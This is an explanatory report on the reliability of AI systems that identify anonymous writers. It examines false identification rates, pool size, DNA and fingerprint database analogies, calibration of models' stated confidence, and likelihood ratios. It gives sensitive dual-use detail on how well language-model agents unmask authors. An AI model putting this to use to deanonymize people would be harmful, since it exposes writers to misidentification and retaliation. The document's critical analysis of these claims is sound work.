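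A test with 5,000 non-matchable queries can't measure a rate that low. A single wrong name among them would make the measured FPIR 0.02%, which is 200 times too high, and the calculated precision would be about 4%. The system must therefore have named nobody for the non-matchable queries at the chosen minimum score. This would also explain the surprising trend. When the measured FPIR is zero, the last term of the formula vanishes and π cancels out of the rest, so the calculated precision no longer depends on how rare matchable queries are.

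The true error rate can be above zero even when a test finds no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain this to surgeons who report operations without complications. If something has not happened in n cases, the upper 95% limit for its true rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This is because at a true rate of 3/n, n cases in a row would pass without the event only about 5% of the time.

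For 5,000 queries, the upper limit on the false attribution rate is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, the million queries would produce about 600 false attributions alongside the nine right names, for a precision of about 1.5%. The results are compatible with a precision anywhere from 1.5% to 90%, but the lower end is more plausible. If the researchers set the minimum score just above the highest score of any non-matchable query, as they probably did, a fresh set of 5,000 such queries would produce about one wrong name on average, which again gives a precision of about 4%.

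Another of their results casts doubt on the claim. They sorted all 10,000 queries by how closely the best candidate resembled the query, to see whether the matchable ones would rank highest. The order was barely better than random. A score like that seems unlikely to yield about 450 correct names and no names for non-matchable queries, unless the few hundred closest pairs behave very differently from the rest.

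Lermen and colleagues warn that the measure "has high variance for small π values" and that accurate estimates would take many reruns, which they could not afford. They also left the full version of their system out of this analysis. That version ranks matches by comparing queries with one another, so its precision can't be recalculated afterwards for a different mix.

The same data support a more modest claim quite well. If one query in ten is matchable and recall is 9%, precision would be at least 85% even with the FPIR at its upper limit. But to show an FPIR of one in a million, a tester would need to run about three million non-matchable queries without getting a single wrong name.

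A useful test of the web agent would need far fewer queries. If the agent gave no wrong names in 3,000 non-matchable queries, that would put its FPIR below 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 per profile, so the runs would cost $3,000 to $12,000. Collecting queries from 3,000 people the agent can't find would be much harder than paying for the runs.

### Larger pools

The number of candidates also matters. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 63% with 10,000 and 55% with 89,000. When the system only searched for similar profiles, recall fell from 48% to 27% over the same range. Letting a model reason about the shortlist therefore reduced the drop in recall as the number of candidates grew.

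They then drew a straight line through these results, assuming that recall drops by the same number of percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. The line gives 45% recall for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. A similar line for the Reddit histories split by date gives about 35% for a million, down from 67% for 10,000. Lermen and colleagues call that extrapolation coarse and advise reading it "with large margins of error".

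The margins may be larger than they look. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, studied 476 curves of this kind, for data including faces, phone records and writing. They found that predictions from straight lines and other simple curves could be far too high or too low. In one of their examples, a technique identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. A straight line would predict 61% for 10,000 people, but their model predicts 21%.

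Even their model becomes less accurate when it extrapolates to much larger pools. For techniques that work from noisy data, such as faces or writing, its typical error was 10 percentage points when the pool grew tenfold and 23 points when it grew a thousandfold. Going from 89,000 candidates to 100 million is slightly more than a thousandfold increase, and an error of 23 points would be nearly as large as the predicted recall of 27%.

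Rocher and colleagues also expect authorship attribution to fail quickly once the pool exceeds 100 to 1,000 people, except for a few writers with unusual styles or topics. Their data came from an older system tested on 500 authors. Lermen and colleagues' system, which relies mainly on content, lost only 13 points when the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, so the prediction doesn't seem to hold for newer systems that can use biographical details.

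Both teams measured the effect of pool size only on matchable queries. For a non-matchable query, a larger pool contains more people who happen to fit. If each has a chance q of fitting by coincidence, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of N people fits is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

When N × q is well below one, the chance of a false match is close to N × q. A q of one in 100,000 gave a 59% chance of a false match among 89,000 accounts. At the same rate, the chance is only 1% among 1,000 people and about 10% among 10,000. Among a million people, somebody will almost certainly fit, and on average ten will.

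An FPIR measured with 10,000 candidates may therefore be far lower than the rate in a pool of a million. Lermen and colleagues varied the share of queries that had a match in a pool of 10,000 candidates, and varied the pool size when every query had a match, but never varied both together. When someone searches the whole internet for an anonymous writer, the pool is huge and the author may not be in it.

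### The dispute over DNA databases

Police face the same problem when they search a DNA database. In an ordinary case, they already suspect someone and compare that person's DNA with a sample from the crime scene. When they have no suspect, they can search the database for anyone who matches. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1990s about whether a match from such a search is weaker evidence than a match with an existing suspect.

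*DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999) describes two cautious answers from the National Research Council. In 1992, a committee pointed out that a DNA pattern shared by one person in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of turning up by coincidence among 1,000 people. It recommended that police use a database match only as grounds for testing the suspect again at other places on the DNA, and that the jury hear only about the second test. In 1996, another committee allowed the original match as evidence but wanted experts to multiply the probability of a coincidence by the size of the database. If a profile occurs in one person in 10 million and the database has 100,000 people, the expert would give the jury a figure of one in 100.

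Donnelly and Friedman think that both committees answered the wrong question. The jury has to decide whether the defendant left the sample, not whether somebody in the database did. A larger database is more likely to contain a coincidental match, but the defendant's profile is just as rare however the police found it. The search has also ruled out everyone else in the database, which slightly strengthens the case. However, there is usually no other evidence against a person found this way.

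Suppose that 10 million people could have left the sample in that example, each equally likely to have done so. On average, about one other person outside the database will also match, so there is about a 50% chance that the match is the right person. The chance would also have been about 50% if the police had tested only that one person, picked at random. But if a witness had already made it 50% likely that this person was there, the same match would raise the odds to about 10 million to one.

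According to *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021), most Bayesian statisticians, who work from prior odds in this way, agree that the search doesn't weaken the match. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) tries to reconcile the two camps using N × q, the expected number of coincidental matches. For a full DNA profile this number is tiny, perhaps one in a million for a database of a million people, and the size of the database hardly matters. For surveillance systems that look for people with a certain combination of traits, it is far above one, and most matches are wrong. Donnelly and Friedman would presumably reply that the match is no weaker as evidence in the second case, but that the person named is still probably innocent because the match was never strong enough to overcome such low starting odds.

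Anonymous writing is much closer to the surveillance case. *Developing criteria and data to determine best options* puts the chance of a coincidental match between unrelated people at about one in 10 million for a search of 100 million profiles, using the 13 DNA markers then standard in the United States. Nobody has comparable figures for coincidental matches on a writer's job, home town and phrasing.

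Even DNA matches can be doubtful when a profile is less rare. *Forensic identification* (2012) works through a search of two million people for a profile that occurs in one person in 10 million. About half of such searches produce exactly one match, and that match is the offender only five times out of six. These figures imply a 50% chance that the offender is in the database. If that chance were 10%, a lone match would be right only about 36% of the time.

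How likely a chatbot is to have named the right person depends, as with a match from a database search, on the other evidence against that person. If an employer already has good reason to suspect a former employee, and a chatbot with no information about that suspicion names the same person, the attribution could be strong evidence. But if the employer had no suspect until the chatbot named one, the person may still be more likely innocent than guilty.

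### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

The fingerprint error after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 also began with a database search. The FBI ran a partial print from the Spanish police through a system that held the prints of more than 47 million people. The system returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and on 19 March the FBI identified him as the source.

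The fingerprint that the FBI attributed to Brandon Mayfield was not his. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes round-the-clock surveillance followed by his arrest on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, and Mayfield was released the next day. The FBI withdrew its identification after receiving the Algerian man's prints. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Algerian man's prints weren't in the FBI's database and that the query was non-matchable from the start.

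The two prints were unusually similar, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the error. An FBI examiner had marked 15 points of similarity between the print and Mayfield's finger, and examiners later used ten of the same points to identify the true source. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all believed the print was Mayfield's. The expert later said he had never seen or read of prints from two different people that shared even eight such points.

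His experience was a poor guide because he was now looking at the closest match among hundreds of millions of fingers. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General points out that the computer is designed to find the source of a print if it is in the database, but also "the closest possible non-matches". Searching a large database therefore finds the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. One fingerprint specialist saw 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had started with a computer search. He didn't say how many correct identifications started the same way, so this doesn't give an error rate, but it is what we would expect if searches turn up lookalikes. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* also warns that lookalikes become more common as databases grow.

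When an agent searches the web for an anonymous writer who doesn't appear there, it finds whoever resembles them most. A person who checks the result will see a long list of details that fit, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent chose the candidate for fitting those details.

Once there is a name, other facts about the person can also start to look like evidence. The FBI learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. Neither fact would have connected him with Madrid without the fingerprint match. Donnelly and Friedman warn that a database match can taint whatever investigators find afterwards, and they would leave lawyers to argue about this before the jury.

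### Choosing π when nobody knows it

The share of matchable queries, π, is sometimes easy to measure. People on the public list of ICML reviewers had written about 84% of the reviews in Desai and colleagues' sample, so π was about 0.84 for that list. But π can also depend on the system. The 20-name shortlists from Zhang and Zhang's agent included the true author for only 1.2% of news articles without a database of journalists, and for 78.1% with one. Extending the shortlist to 100 names raised the share to 93.1%. If the shortlist is the candidate pool, π rose from 0.012 to 0.931, although the articles were just as anonymous as before.

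Adding people to a pool makes it more likely to contain the author, but also more likely to contain someone else who writes like them. *Forensic identification* models the same tradeoff for DNA databases, assuming that police add the most likely offenders first. A database with 10% of the population would then have a 31% chance of containing the offender. As the database grew, a lone match would become less reliable until the database covered a quarter of the population, then more reliable. Nobody knows whether writing follows a similar curve, but extending a search from one forum to the whole web could plausibly make a match less reliable.

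Someone with a large batch of texts can estimate π from how often the system names anybody:

π = (share of queries given a name − FPIR) / (TPR + FMR − FPIR)

If the web agent named someone for 12% of a batch and its FPIR was 5%, π would be about 10%, and 56% of the names would be right. But if its FPIR was 10%, π would be about 3%, and only 17% of the names would be right. The method therefore depends on measuring FPIR accurately, and it also assumes that the three rates from the test hold for the new texts.

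For the web agent with an FPIR of 5%, a name is more likely wrong than right when π is below about 8%, or one query in 13. For a single text, an employer may find it easier to judge whether π is above this threshold than to estimate it exactly. If the review describes last month's redundancies in detail and the company has a public page for everyone who left, π may be well above 8%. If a competitor could have invented the review, π may be well below 8%.

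Because π varies so much between uses, a test should report precision as a curve over the full range of π. Precision at a single value of π can rank two systems in the wrong order for a given use. Suppose system A has a recall of 67%, an FMR of 2% and an FPIR of 5%, while system B has a recall of 60%, an FMR of 7% and an FPIR of 0.5%. If every query is matchable, A has the higher precision, at 97% against 90%. If only one query in ten is matchable, B has the higher precision, at 84% against 59%. A buyer who saw only the closed-set result would choose A, even for a use where it would falsely name more people than B.

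The curve also needs an uncertainty band, because a small error in the FPIR matters more as π falls. In Lermen and colleagues' Reddit test, the band would be fairly narrow if one query in ten were matchable. At one in 10,000, it would run from 1.5% to 90%, so it would be better to end the curve well before that point. Testers should also report the number of non-matchable queries and the size of the pool, because readers need both to judge how low π can go before the data no longer support the curve.

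## Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

Precision is the share of names in a batch that are correct, but someone with a single anonymous text wants to know how likely one name is to be correct. A model can state its confidence in that name, such as 85%. That figure can be read as a probability only if about 85% of the names the model gives with 85% confidence are correct.

### Calibration and ranking

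A system is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that 70% of the names it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Ranking is a separate skill. A system ranks well if it is more confident about its right names than its wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Suppose a system gives 100 names at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Names | Right | Share right | Gap |
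|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 20 points |
| 30% | 30 | 3 | 10% | 20 points |

The model's stated confidence is useful for ranking the names it gives. Someone who kept only the names in the top confidence group would discard 45 of the 57 wrong names and lose 15 of the 43 right ones. But the stated confidence is 20 points too high in every group.

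A reliability diagram plots the share of names that are correct against the stated confidence. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, and these three would lie 20 percentage points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of this gap, weighted by the number of names in each group, and here it is 0.20.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful system. If the system in the table had attached 43% to every name, its ECE would be zero, because 43 of the 100 names are right, but nobody could use the numbers to tell right names from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the stated probabilities separate right names from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right name and 0 for a wrong one. At a stated 90%, a right name scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores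 0.81. The system in the table scores 0.223, where lower is better. A system that always stated 43% would score 0.245, slightly worse despite its perfect calibration. Lowering each stated probability in the table by 20 points would reduce the score to 0.183.

That correction would not change the order of the names. The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of ranking alone, is the chance that a randomly chosen right name has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For this table it is 0.78 before and after the correction, compared with an expected 0.5 for random confidences.

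### Stated confidence against a tournament

Lermen and colleagues call the last step of their matching system "Calibrate", but in the terms above it only ranks the proposed matches by plausibility, so that the researchers can set a minimum score for the precision they want. They don't check whether matches with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Their results don't depend on whether the scores are accurate in this sense, because halving every score and the minimum would produce the same names.

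They tried two ways to get the order. In the first, a model takes one proposed match at a time, compares its two profiles, and states its confidence that they belong to the same person.

The second is a tournament in which a model sees two proposed matches side by side and picks the more plausible one. Each round pairs matches with similar win-loss records so far, and the results update a rating for every match. In the test on Reddit histories split by date, this took 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons.

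The difference between two ratings predicts which match would win. Adding the same amount to every rating would leave these predictions unchanged, so a rating is meaningful only within its own batch. Some match would still rank first even if no query had a true match in the pool. The method also needs a large batch, so it is useless to someone with one anonymous text.

The table shows recall for each method in the two Reddit tests.

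| Test | How the system ordered its matches | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film comments | Stated confidence (GPT-5.2) | 8.7% | 3.1% |
| Film comments | Tournament (GPT-5-mini) | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Histories split by date | Similarity score | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Histories split by date | Tournament (GPT-5-mini) | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Stated confidence clearly beat the tournament on the film comments, but it came from a much stronger model that had also reasoned at length. On the split histories, the tournament was compared with a weak baseline, a similarity score that measures only how alike two summaries are. So we can't tell from these tests whether stated confidence or a tournament is better when the same model does both. Lermen and colleagues suggest that sorting adds little once a strong model has checked each match carefully.

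The amount of reasoning behind a stated confidence seems to matter most when the user wants very few errors. In the test that matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, GPT-5.2 checked each proposed match with either low or high reasoning effort. At 90% precision, recall was about the same (55% with low effort and 54% with high). At 99% precision, recall was 36% with low effort and 45% with high.

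### Confidence and accuracy in six models

Desai and colleagues asked each model to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with every name. They report the results for their public texts, which were stories, research papers, Reddit comments and published peer reviews. The models include Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer Google model than Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Right, among answers at 25% confidence or more | Share of answers at 25% or more | Wrong at 80% or more, as a share of all answers |
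|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | 86.6% | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 76.2% | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | 52.8% | 28.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | 52.6% | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | 52.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.8% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 72.0% | 5.1% |

Fable's stated confidence was a good guide to which of its answers were right, but it was too low. Fable was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more, and the other figures imply that it was right only about 7% of the time below that. Its confidence averaged 17.5% over all its answers, so it can't have averaged more than 70% for the most confident quarter.

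DeepSeek's stated confidence was far too high. Among the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence, the average confidence must have been about 50% or higher, but only 7% were right.

Desai and colleagues don't report an ECE or a Brier score. The ECE is at least the gap between the first two columns, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. That gap is about 0.10 for Fable, 0.02 for Opus and 0.37 for DeepSeek. The true ECEs could be much higher, especially for Opus, whose averages nearly agree.

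The researchers conclude that someone can rely on Fable's confident answers "and be right almost every time". That is too strong for the 25% level, where Fable gave about 775 answers and roughly 100 of them named the wrong person. The 0.3% in the last column, about nine people, is a share of all Fable's answers, most of which had low confidence. The table doesn't show how many of the names given at 85% confidence are wrong, which is what someone who gets such a name needs to know.

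One reliability diagram covers the public texts and another covers the 398 private reviews. The first pools all the public texts, so a reader can't tell whether 50% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy for a Reddit comment as for a short story. Neither diagram includes the ICML reviews.

It also matters what the confidence refers to. When Fable had to say which AI model had written a text, its stated confidence referred to the exact model, which it rarely got right. Judging that confidence by whether Fable named the right company would make it look extremely underconfident, because it did so for 190 of the 192 texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models where it stated between 30% and 40%. The authorship test has a milder version of this problem, because naming any co-author of a research paper counted as correct. Papers made up only about 4% of the public texts, so this can't explain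 much of Fable's underconfidence.

### Familiarity with the writer

Desai and colleagues' familiarity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, also rank writers well by how often Fable identifies them. Fable named the right reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3, and for none by people it rated 0. When they repeated the Reddit test five times, Fable was right every time for 93% of comments by users with the highest familiarity rating and for 0.4% of comments by users with the lowest.

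Opus's ratings separated the Reddit users it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much a user had posted in the past year. One model's ratings also predicted another model's success. Opus correctly attributed 56% of the stories by writers whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as known, and under 1% of the rest.

Writers can therefore estimate their own risk by asking a model how well it knows them. The ratings are much less helpful to a reader with an anonymous text, because they apply to the true author, whose name is missing. The reader could ask how well the model knows the person it named, but a model working from memory mostly names people it knows, so a wrong name would probably get a high rating too.

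### Confidence after a web search

Studies of ordinary factual questions find overconfidence more often than the underconfidence seen in Fable. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that calibration depends on the wording of the request and the form of the answer, and that prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence. Combining stated confidence with repeated samples can help. Repetition alone is a moderately good guide to whether a named author is correct. When Fable gave the same Reddit username five times in a row, it was right 77% of the time.

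Web search can make a model more overconfident. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model on general-knowledge questions with no search tool, with one, and after training to use one. They compared its confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three setups. On one set of questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% with search and 95% after the training. Letting the model run code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems. On one set, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 92% with code, and to 87% after training.

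The researchers' explanation is that search results are noisy and seem to support many answers, while code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake. If so, identifying an author has the same problem as answering general-knowledge questions. An agent that suspects the wrong scientist will find a web page full of matching details, but no page showing that someone else gave the interview.

Larger commercial models were also less well calibrated with search in Kale's *Look It Up* (2025, now including experiments from August 2026). On 783 questions about past facts, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73% to 87%, and its ECE from 0.08 to 0.21. Overconfidence, which is Kale's explanation, can't be the whole cause. If GPT-5 had stated 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE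 would have been only 0.09, so it must have given some right answers with too little confidence.

The effect of search also depends on the task. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of agents that forecast events, search helped in economics and sports but often made no difference or did harm in politics and science. The paper also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

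No published test shows how well calibrated a web agent is when it names anonymous writers. Lermen and colleagues' agent either settled on a name or gave up, so they could report only one level of precision. Li's agent rated its confidence in its candidates, and one of its seven "very high" ratings went to a match that could not have been correct. Seven ratings are too few to measure calibration, but the error is a reason not to assume that an agent's top rating is reliable.

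### When fewer authors can be found

A perfectly calibrated system becomes miscalibrated when the share of matchable queries changes. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 matchable queries and 10,000 non-matchable ones, and the system gives 1,000 names at 90% confidence. Of these, 900 are right and 100 are for queries from writers who weren't in the pool, so the stated 90% is correct for this mix.

Now suppose someone runs the same system on 20,000 texts of which only one in a hundred is matchable. The 200 matchable queries are a fiftieth as many as before, so the system gives 18 right names at this confidence level instead of 900. The 19,800 non-matchable queries are nearly twice as many as before, so it gives 198 wrong names. Each of these 216 names still has a stated confidence of 90%, but only 8% are right.

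The general rule uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds that the name is right = old odds × (new odds that a query is matchable / old odds that a query is matchable)

At 90% confidence, the old odds are 9:1. The odds that a query is matchable fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so the new odds are 9:99, or a probability of about 8%. The table applies the rule to other confidence levels.

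| Confidence, calibrated where half the queries are matchable | True chance if 1 in 10 is matchable | If 1 in 100 is | If 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The rows always stay in the same order, so the ranking still holds even though the probabilities change. But if one text in a hundred is matchable, a name has a 90% chance of being right only if its chance in the original test would have been 99.9%. To check a claim of 99.9%, a tester would need thousands of names at that level.

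The rule assumes that the non-matchable texts resemble those in the test, that the candidate pool hasn't grown, and that every wrong name came from a non-matchable query, where the system couldn't have found the writer. If half of the 100 wrong names had come from matchable queries, the 90% would fall to 15% instead of 8%. If all 100 had, it would stay at 90% however rare matchable queries became. A tester therefore needs to report, for each level of confidence, how many wrong names came from matchable queries and how many from non-matchable ones.

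Fable's understatement may be partly a product of the test, which included many writers Fable knew well. When Fable stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. If the odds that Fable could recognize the writer were a tenth of those in the test, the same calculation would lower that figure to about 39%. Fable's low stated confidence could then be about right, and a user who had learned from the test to treat a stated 30% as near certainty would be trusting it too much.

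A limited list of suspects can hide the problem completely. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) showed models a paper's title and abstract with five plausible authors and had them divide probability among the five. They then added names to a list of suspects until the combined probability reached a chosen level of confidence. This is a sensible way to measure how far a model narrows the field, but if the five probabilities have to add up to 100%, they leave no room for the possibility that somebody else wrote the paper.

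### Correcting the numbers

A tester with enough texts of known authorship can correct a model's stated confidence without changing the model. They record the stated confidence for each text, work out how often the model was right at each level, and use that share in place of the stated number. For the system in the first table, 90% would become 70%, 60% would become 40%, and 30% would become 10%. Isotonic regression, a common method, does this and ensures that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one. The tester must then check the correction on other texts, because it will always look good on the data that produced it.

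Recalibrating a model's confidence with isotonic regression can greatly reduce its expected calibration error (ECE). In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), this method cut a model's ECE from 0.618 to 0.029 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it cut the ECE of several models from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032.

A model's stated confidence does carry information, though on an unreliable scale. In the *Causal Evidence* experiments, the corrected confidence numbers helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities it computes internally for each answer. This result also bears on a more basic objection. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text, from a model that has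 learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right.

Recalibration can correct a model's stated confidence, but it can't give the model more information about who wrote a text. A recalibrated DeepSeek would put about 7% confidence on most of the names it gives and under 1% on the rest. Those figures would be accurate, and a user would have reason to ignore nearly everything it said about authorship.

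Training may improve the ranking as well. Xuan and colleagues trained small search agents with a reward that depended on both the answer and the stated confidence. A right answer scored at least one point, and more if the agent was confident, while a wrong answer scored at most zero, with a penalty that grew with the square of the confidence. This training cut ECE by up to 68% and raised the AUC by up to 17%, and the benefits carried over to new questions and to live web search. But they tested factual questions, and an agent trained on those might still be overconfident about authors.

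Any correction method has to be based on cases that resemble the ones it will be used on. In the Amazon review experiments by Ishihara and colleagues, a system set up with reviews on the wrong subjects gave results worse than having no evidence. A correction for one model may also fail for its successor. At 25% confidence or more, Opus was right 76% of the time, and Fable, released seven weeks later, was right 87% of the time. If only the share of matchable queries differs, the odds rule can adjust the numbers, given a reasonable estimate of the new share.

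The correction also takes a lot of data. If 45 of 50 names at a given confidence level are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is 79% to 96%. A tester who wants a separate correction for each text type and confidence range would need hundreds of names for every combination.

Lermen and colleagues already had the data for a simple version of this test. For the split histories, they used one set of users to develop the system and a separate set for the final results. They could have chosen the minimum similarity score that gave 90% precision on the first set, then reported the precision at that same score on the second. This would have shown, at least for users like these, how precise the system is when someone has to set the minimum before seeing the answers.

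Correcting a model's confidence scores requires texts of known authorship, and hardly any exist for writers who take care to hide their identity. An investigator can still use uncorrected scores to decide which names in a large batch to check first. But an employer with one anonymous review needs to know the probability that the named person wrote it, which an uncorrected score doesn't provide.

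## Should a system report the strength of the evidence instead of a name?

The probability that a particular person wrote an anonymous review depends partly on things that aren't in the text, such as how many other people could have written it. Many forensic scientists therefore think an expert should leave that probability to the judge or jury, and report only how strongly the writing points to that person. They measure this with the likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if that person wrote the review than if someone else did.

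Suppose a former employee's emails closely resemble the review. If her emails would be this similar 50% of the time when she was the author, and a stranger's emails would be this similar 0.5% of the time, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 100. An LR of 1 is neutral, and an LR below 1 favours another author. The numerator measures similarity, and the denominator measures how common that similarity is. Two texts can be very alike and still have an LR near 1 if nearly everyone writes that way.

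The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales are among the supporters of reporting the strength of the evidence, according to *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that an expert who directly asserts who wrote a text goes beyond the expert's role.

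However, a likelihood ratio (LR) can't entirely replace a name, because it always measures the evidence that a particular person wrote the text. It suits an employer who already suspects someone, but an employer who asks an agent to find the author will still get a name, with an LR attached.

### One text and 100,000 possible authors

To use an LR, a reader needs odds from before the writing was considered, known as prior odds:

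odds after the evidence = prior odds × LR

Suppose 100,000 people could have written a text, all equally likely, and a system reports an LR of 1,000 for one of them. The prior odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of about 1 to 100, so there is about a 1% chance that this person is the author. Counting people gives the same answer. If the text fits its real author perfectly and one in 1,000 other people equally well, about 100 others fit, and this person is one of about 101 candidates.

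| People who could have written the text | Prior odds | Odds after an LR of 1,000 | Chance that the named person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 49 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 10 million | 1 to 9,999,999 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |

Suppose a stranger's writing would fit this well only one time in 1,000, and there are 100,000 possible authors. About 100 other people would fit, so the chance that one of them wrote the text is about 99%. The prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore the prior odds and conclude that this chance is only one in 1,000. The opposite mistake, called the defence attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss the evidence as worthless because 100 other people fit. The evidence has cut the field from 100,000 people to about 101, and a small amount of other evidence might now settle who wrote the text.

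The prior odds can also account for the chance that the author isn't among the candidates. If there is only a 10% chance that the author is among the 100,000, each person's prior odds fall to about one in a million, and an LR of 1,000 raises that person's chance of being the author to only 0.1%. The LR stays the same. This is an advantage over a stated confidence, which becomes inaccurate whenever the share of matchable queries changes.

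### From a similarity score to a likelihood ratio

Most text-comparison programs produce a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how alike two texts are. To turn the score into an LR, a tester runs the program on many pairs of texts by known authors. Suppose scores close to 0.8 turn up in 150 of 1,000 same-author pairs and 10 of 1,000 different-author pairs. A score near 0.8 is then 15 times as common when the author is the same, so its LR is 15.

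Few pairs will have exactly the score in question, so testers usually fit a line through all of them by a method called logistic regression:

log LR = a + b × score

The known pairs determine a and b. The tester has to give the two kinds of pair equal total weight. Otherwise the output will include the tester's own prior odds, and a reader who adds theirs will count prior odds twice.

Ghatpande and colleagues did this for Japanese blogs. They took two posts of about 1,000 characters by each of 2,287 bloggers and used different bloggers to train, calibrate and test the system. They compared the posts in seven ways, including pairs of adjacent characters, comma placement, and numerical summaries from language models, and combined the seven scores into one LR.

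The LRs for separate clues can be multiplied only if the clues are independent. Suppose a post reveals that its author is a nurse, which is true of one person in 100, and works nights, which is true of one in 20. Multiplying gives an LR of 2,000. But if a third of nurses work nights, one person in 300 fits both clues, and the LR is 300. Ghatpande and colleagues used logistic regression to combine clues too, since it can estimate from the known pairs how much the clues overlap.

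### How to score a set of likelihood ratios

A tester can't mark an LR of 10 simply right or wrong. The usual score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

Each pair incurs a penalty that is small if the LR points strongly the right way and large if it points strongly the wrong way. Here is a test with four pairs:

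| True answer | LR | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | 100 | 0.014 |
| Same author | 10 | 0.138 |
| Different authors | 0.1 | 0.138 |
| Different authors | 10 | 3.459 |

The averages are 0.076 for the same-author pairs and 1.798 for the others, so Cllr is about 0.94. The penalty for an LR of 1 is always exactly 1, so a system that provides no evidence, giving every pair an LR of 1, scores 1. This system is barely better, although it got three of the four pairs right. If the last LR had been 0.1, Cllr would have been 0.11. If it had been 100, Cllr would have been 1.74, and a user would have done better to ignore the system.

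It is hard to say what counts as a good Cllr. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems and found no clear answer. The values depended heavily on the dataset, and in speaker recognition alone they ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. For scale, a system whose LRs always pointed the right way with the same strength would score 0.3 if they were about 4 for texts by the same author and a quarter for texts by different authors. It would score 0.05 if they were about 28 and 1/28. Real systems reach such scores with a mixture of stronger, weaker and misleading LRs.

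Cllr also penalizes evidence that wrongly points away from the true author and evidence that wrongly points to an innocent person equally. It gives equal weight to same-author and different-author pairs, whereas someone who searches a large pool compares the text with innocent people almost every time. Van Lierop and colleagues mention a plot that extends Cllr to other prior odds, which would suit such searches better.

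Cllr can be split into a part for poor ranking and a part for poor calibration. To separate them, the tester adjusts the LRs to be as well calibrated as possible without changing their order, then recalculates the score. The recalculated score is the part due to poor ranking, and the rest of the original Cllr is due to poor calibration.

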